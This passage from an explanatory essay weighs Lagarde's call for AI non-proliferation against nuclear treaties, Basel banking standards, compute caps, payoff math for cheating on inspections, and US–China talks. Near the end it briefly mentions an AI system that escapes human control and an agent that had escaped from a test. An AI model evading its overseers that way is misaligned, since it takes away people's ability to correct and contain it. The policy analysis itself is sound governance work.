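The last step follows for an agreement about criminals and payment systems, but not for one that would restrict what the United States itself may build, because a country can want safer banks and still want to win the AI race. An argument for such restrictions would need the further premise that the danger of an unrestrained race outweighs the value of winning it. Lagarde did not argue for this in the reported speech.

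### From Bologna to Venice

Lagarde had made a more modest proposal seven months earlier in *Technology, fragmentation and the new uncertainty* (Lagarde, 2026), a lecture in Bologna on 5 March. Her argument started with trade. No country owns the whole AI supply chain. China refines about 90% of critical minerals and rare earths, American firms lead in designing advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates their manufacture. She cited an estimate that making each major region self-sufficient in chips would cost over $1 trillion upfront and raise prices by 35–65%. Developers also need customers everywhere to recover the cost of training, and the EU makes up a fifth of the world AI market. Every major economy, including the United States, would therefore lose if the world split into blocs.

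Lagarde proposed three layers of cooperation, so that if one failed the others would remain. Countries would reform global institutions such as the World Trade Organization, work more closely with allies, and maintain a "minimum viable cooperation" with rivals. For AI, this minimum was a basic code of conduct, starting with openness about the most dangerous capabilities and ways to manage incidents before they escalate. It included no cap on anyone's models. She called Cold War arms control only a partial precedent, since today's economic vulnerabilities are less evenly matched.

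In the layer of her plan for allies, Lagarde wanted coordinated export controls to stop critical technologies from leaking to rivals. That part of the plan looks awkward now, because three months later a US export control cut off the allies too.

Lagarde spoke in Venice days after that order, at a symposium on work and AI. She said the world ultimately needs some form of AI governance like the non-proliferation agreements of the Cold War, according to 信報財經新聞. She also said that Europe couldn't stop AI and could only prepare for it, so she wasn't calling for a halt to development.

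In October Lagarde cited both non-proliferation, which stops more countries from getting a weapon, and arms control, which limits the weapons the superpowers already have. Europe has few frontier models, so under a strict non-proliferation regime it would mostly be promising to go without them, even though Lagarde wants it to develop its own. Europe would presumably ask for guaranteed access in return.

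### What the nuclear agreements limited

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons but promised not to help others acquire them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these countries don't divert uranium or plutonium to bombs. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

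The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted more nuclear powers, and the Soviets particularly feared a West German bomb. Many of the countries that gave up the option of a bomb already had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today. The treaty deserves some of the credit, along with alliances and the difficulty of making a bomb. But it couldn't stop a determined member like North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

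The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two sites, with up to 100 defensive missiles at each. A separate interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The two sides monitored each other by satellite, without inspectors, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers. "Trust but verify", the principle Lagarde cited in Bologna, was Ronald Reagan's motto for a 1987 treaty that did allow inspections.

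Satellites could count launchers but not the warheads inside the missiles, so negotiators limited launchers. Both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing.

Each side gave up fairly little by complying. It kept the missiles it had and avoided a costly race to build defences, which the other could have overwhelmed with more missiles. Each also knew it would probably not survive a nuclear war. These reasons to comply did not last indefinitely. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, New START, expired in February 2026, a month before the Bologna lecture.

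The Biological Weapons Convention, another agreement from 1972, is a less encouraging precedent. It bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Like AI, biology has thousands of legitimate laboratories, which makes a forbidden project easy to disguise.

### How AI differs from a missile

Most frontier models belong to companies, unlike missiles, which belonged to governments. A government that signed a treaty would have to make its companies comply and let foreign inspectors examine businesses that hold trade secrets. This is difficult, but there is a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, under which international inspectors visit private chemical plants and have to protect confidential business information. Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the organisation that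 sends these inspectors, co-wrote *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), which cites nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that countries have managed to govern.

Companies could also act before governments do. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers made commitments connected with a proposed slowdown, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor pulls ahead, and promises by American companies don't bind Chinese ones.

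The biggest difference between a trained model and plutonium is that the model is a file that can be copied, while making more plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in about four and a half hours. Police who recover a stolen hard drive can't know how many other copies exist, so recovering it doesn't solve the problem the way recovering stolen plutonium does.

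A ban would also sacrifice more benefits than it did with missiles, which have no civilian use. Since defenders need the same models as attackers, governments would have to restrict who uses a model and for what, and they can't monitor either by satellite.

They could see a large data centre, though. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10^26 calculations, and a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. A run of that size would need about 32,000 chips working for 90 days. A site with that many chips uses tens of megawatts of electricity and is hard to hide. Because so few companies can make advanced chips, authorities could also keep records of where the chips go, much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium.

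But the limit would soon be out of date. If better methods halve the computing needed for the same abilities every year, 4,000 chips will be enough after three years. Developers would have good reason to look for such methods, just as the superpowers had reason to put more warheads on each missile. The negotiators would need to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary data centres under inspection.

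### Would it pay to cheat?

An agreement between the United States and China can work without trust, but each side needs enough confidence that the other is also holding back. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, calls for a pact based on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

How much confidence depends on what winning is worth. The values in this table are invented, and higher is better.

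| | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Both limit their models | 3 | 3 |
| Only the United States races | 4 | 0 |
| Only China races | 0 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

Without inspections, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. They both end up with 1, although they could have had 3.

Now suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a cheat before the cheating pays off, after which both countries race. A country that cheats on a law-abiding rival can expect:

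4(1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

The expected payoff from cheating is less than 3, the value of complying, if the probability of detection, d, is above one-third. Inspectors could therefore miss more than half of all violations and states would still be better off complying.

If a country values winning in secret at 10 instead of 4, however, the expected value of cheating is 10 − 9d, and inspectors have to catch at least 78% of violations to deter it. People who expect advanced AI to give its owner lasting dominance therefore have the most reason to want a pact, but also the most reason to doubt that anyone will keep it. Those who expect ordinary gains that spread quickly should find a pact easier to keep but less necessary.

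The table also treats the rivals as equals. The United States leads, so it may think an open race is worth more than 3, in which case even perfect inspections wouldn't persuade it to accept limits. Lagarde's accusation of short-sightedness is aimed at this view. To support it, she would have to show that the United States is underestimating the damage a race could do at home, for instance through attacks on American banks. In *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, the economics commentator Martin Wolf (2026) proposes a "technological disarmament pact" between the United States and China. He argues that both countries would gain, and thinks the pact would make everyone feel more secure.

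### How bank regulators manage without treaties

Lagarde could have chosen a precedent from central banking. In 1974, the German bank Herstatt failed, and banks abroad never received payments they were waiting for. Central bank governors from the leading economies then set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes standards for banks. The standards have no legal force, so each member has to put them into its own law, and the committee publishes reviews of how faithfully members have done so.

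The Basel Committee's best-known early success came partly through pressure. In 1987, American and British regulators agreed on a common capital standard, which other countries' banks might have to meet to do business in New York and London. A year later, the whole committee agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The rule limited lending, but countries accepted it even while their banks competed fiercely, and over a hundred countries eventually adopted it.

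The method's weakness is that one large member can hold up the rest. The EU has repeatedly postponed the committee's newer rules on trading risk, partly because the United States had not applied its own version and European banks didn't want to be at a disadvantage. The same concern about disadvantage could undo an informal agreement on AI.

The United States and China both belong to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009. Its charter imposes no legal obligations. Its chair ranked AI-driven cyber risk first in August. In 2025 the board published a common format for firms to report cyberattacks and other operational failures, so that authorities in different countries can compare them.

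These bodies work because every member already supervises its own banks, and because banks need permission to operate abroad. They could persuade members to require backups, incident reports or better patching. But they have no authority over companies that train models, and no equivalent body exists for AI developers. The closest is a network of government testing institutes founded in 2024, and China was not a founding member.

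### Where the governments stand

**The United States** objects to global institutions more than to talks. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his government would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to centralise control of AI. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI. According to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, President Trump said around the time of his September summit with President Xi that he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Trump cited the Justice Department as the main guardrail.

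**China** says it wants global rules, with the UN at the centre. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and Mills reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". But China also objects to technology export controls and promotes open-source AI. A non-proliferation agreement that tracked chips and restricted the release of powerful models would require China to compromise on both.

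**The EU** has gone furthest in binding itself. It passed the AI Act, and in September 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. The United States also signed under President Biden, but China has not. The convention doesn't cover national security activities, so it wouldn't restrain a military race. The EU's main leverage is its large market and ASML's chipmaking machines.

The United States and China took a small step six days before Lagarde's speech, when Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by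 November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The dialogue's name suggests a more ambitious agreement than the one Trump and Xi reached. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the two leaders adopted "super intelligence" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence" in general, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The dialogue could therefore cover anything from chatbots to weapons. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) shows that the summit also dealt with tariffs on $30 billion worth of goods and Chinese purchases of American coal. Either side could therefore make progress on AI depend on trade. Mills reported no binding agreement on AI.

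Still, the incident channel is nearly half of what Lagarde asked rivals for in Bologna. Nuclear diplomacy also began with communication. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents. They agreed to the first limits on their long-range missiles in 1972.

The hotline also fits a gloomier view. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board were both responses to financial failures. Lagarde wants governments to agree before a failure happens, which they have done less often. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial exception, because it was meant to prevent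 the spread of weapons that most countries did not yet have.

### Non-proliferation or resilience?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes the nuclear comparison further than Lagarde does. In it, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that governments should keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into the models.

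*Superintelligence Strategy* relies mainly on deterrence between the great powers, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that tried to gain a decisive lead would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert interference and perhaps eventually by attacking data centres. Such deterrence requires no treaty and little trust, but it is an uncomfortable idea for a bank supervisor, because a data centre that a rival disabled might also be running models that banks relied on.

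The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that non-proliferation would be very hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. They add that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure. They would rather build resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it, whoever has the technology.

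This position is compatible with rapid AI progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They still think people and organisations will determine the pace of AI's effects, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence.

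The two approaches complement each other against cyberattacks on banks, even though their supporters disagree. Suppose developers keep a powerful model away from criminals for six months, and a bank needs nine months to replace a vulnerable system. If the bank uses those six months to work on the replacement, it is exposed for three months instead of nine. Anthropic adopted a private version of this policy in the spring when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release.

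Backups and emergency lending can help a financial system survive an outage, but they would be of little use against an AI system that escaped human control. The strongest reasons for capping development therefore concern disasters much larger than a banking crisis. Evidence that AI could disrupt payments supports better security at banks and AI companies, but it isn't enough by itself to justify governments stopping anyone from training a more capable model.

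### What could rivals agree to for the sake of their banks?

A "global agreement" on frontier AI could mean several things, and they differ greatly in what they ask of a country.

| Possible agreement | What a country would give up | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | Some secrecy | Compare reports with failures visible abroad |
| Leave payment systems and bank records alone | A weapon it might want in a war | Trace attacks, slowly and with some uncertainty |
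| Keep the strongest models from criminals | Some sales and open releases | Audit developers' security |
| Cap the training of new models | Possibly its lead | Track chips and inspect data centres |

Lagarde's claim about shared interests is most convincing for bank records. In 2017, Tim Maurer, Ariel Levite and George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, proposed that states promise not to manipulate financial institutions' data and algorithms, and help one another when someone else manipulates them. Because large banks owe one another money across borders, an attacker who corrupts one bank's records may also damage banks in the attacker's own country. China and the United States therefore have a reason not to corrupt each other's bank records, even without goodwill.

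Not every state has that reason. North Korea is largely cut off from the world's banks and steals from them. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. An agreement between the United States and China couldn't change North Korea's incentives, though the two countries could make stolen money harder to launder.

Even defensive cooperation can require countries to share information they would rather keep to themselves. A warning detailed enough to help a foreign bank fix a flaw in its software could also help an attacker exploit the same flaw at banks that haven't fixed it. Since 2021, China has required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. The US government has its own procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Each government has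 reason to suspect that the other would exploit a flaw before passing on a warning about it. It would be safer for the software's maker to prepare a patch first, and for authorities to coordinate when banks in different countries install it.

An earlier US–China promise shows how hard such commitments are to monitor. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, but the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

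Attribution would be harder still with AI agents. In November, Lagarde described cyberattackers as anonymous and difficult to trace, according to a Reuters report cited by EconoTimes. During the Cold War, a country under missile attack could usually expect to know where the missiles came from. A central bank whose payment system failed might not know for weeks whether the cause was a hostile state, a criminal gang or an agent that had escaped from a test. The new US–China channel could help in such a case because Beijing could deny responsibility within hours and offer its logs as evidence, though Washington would still have to decide whether to believe it.
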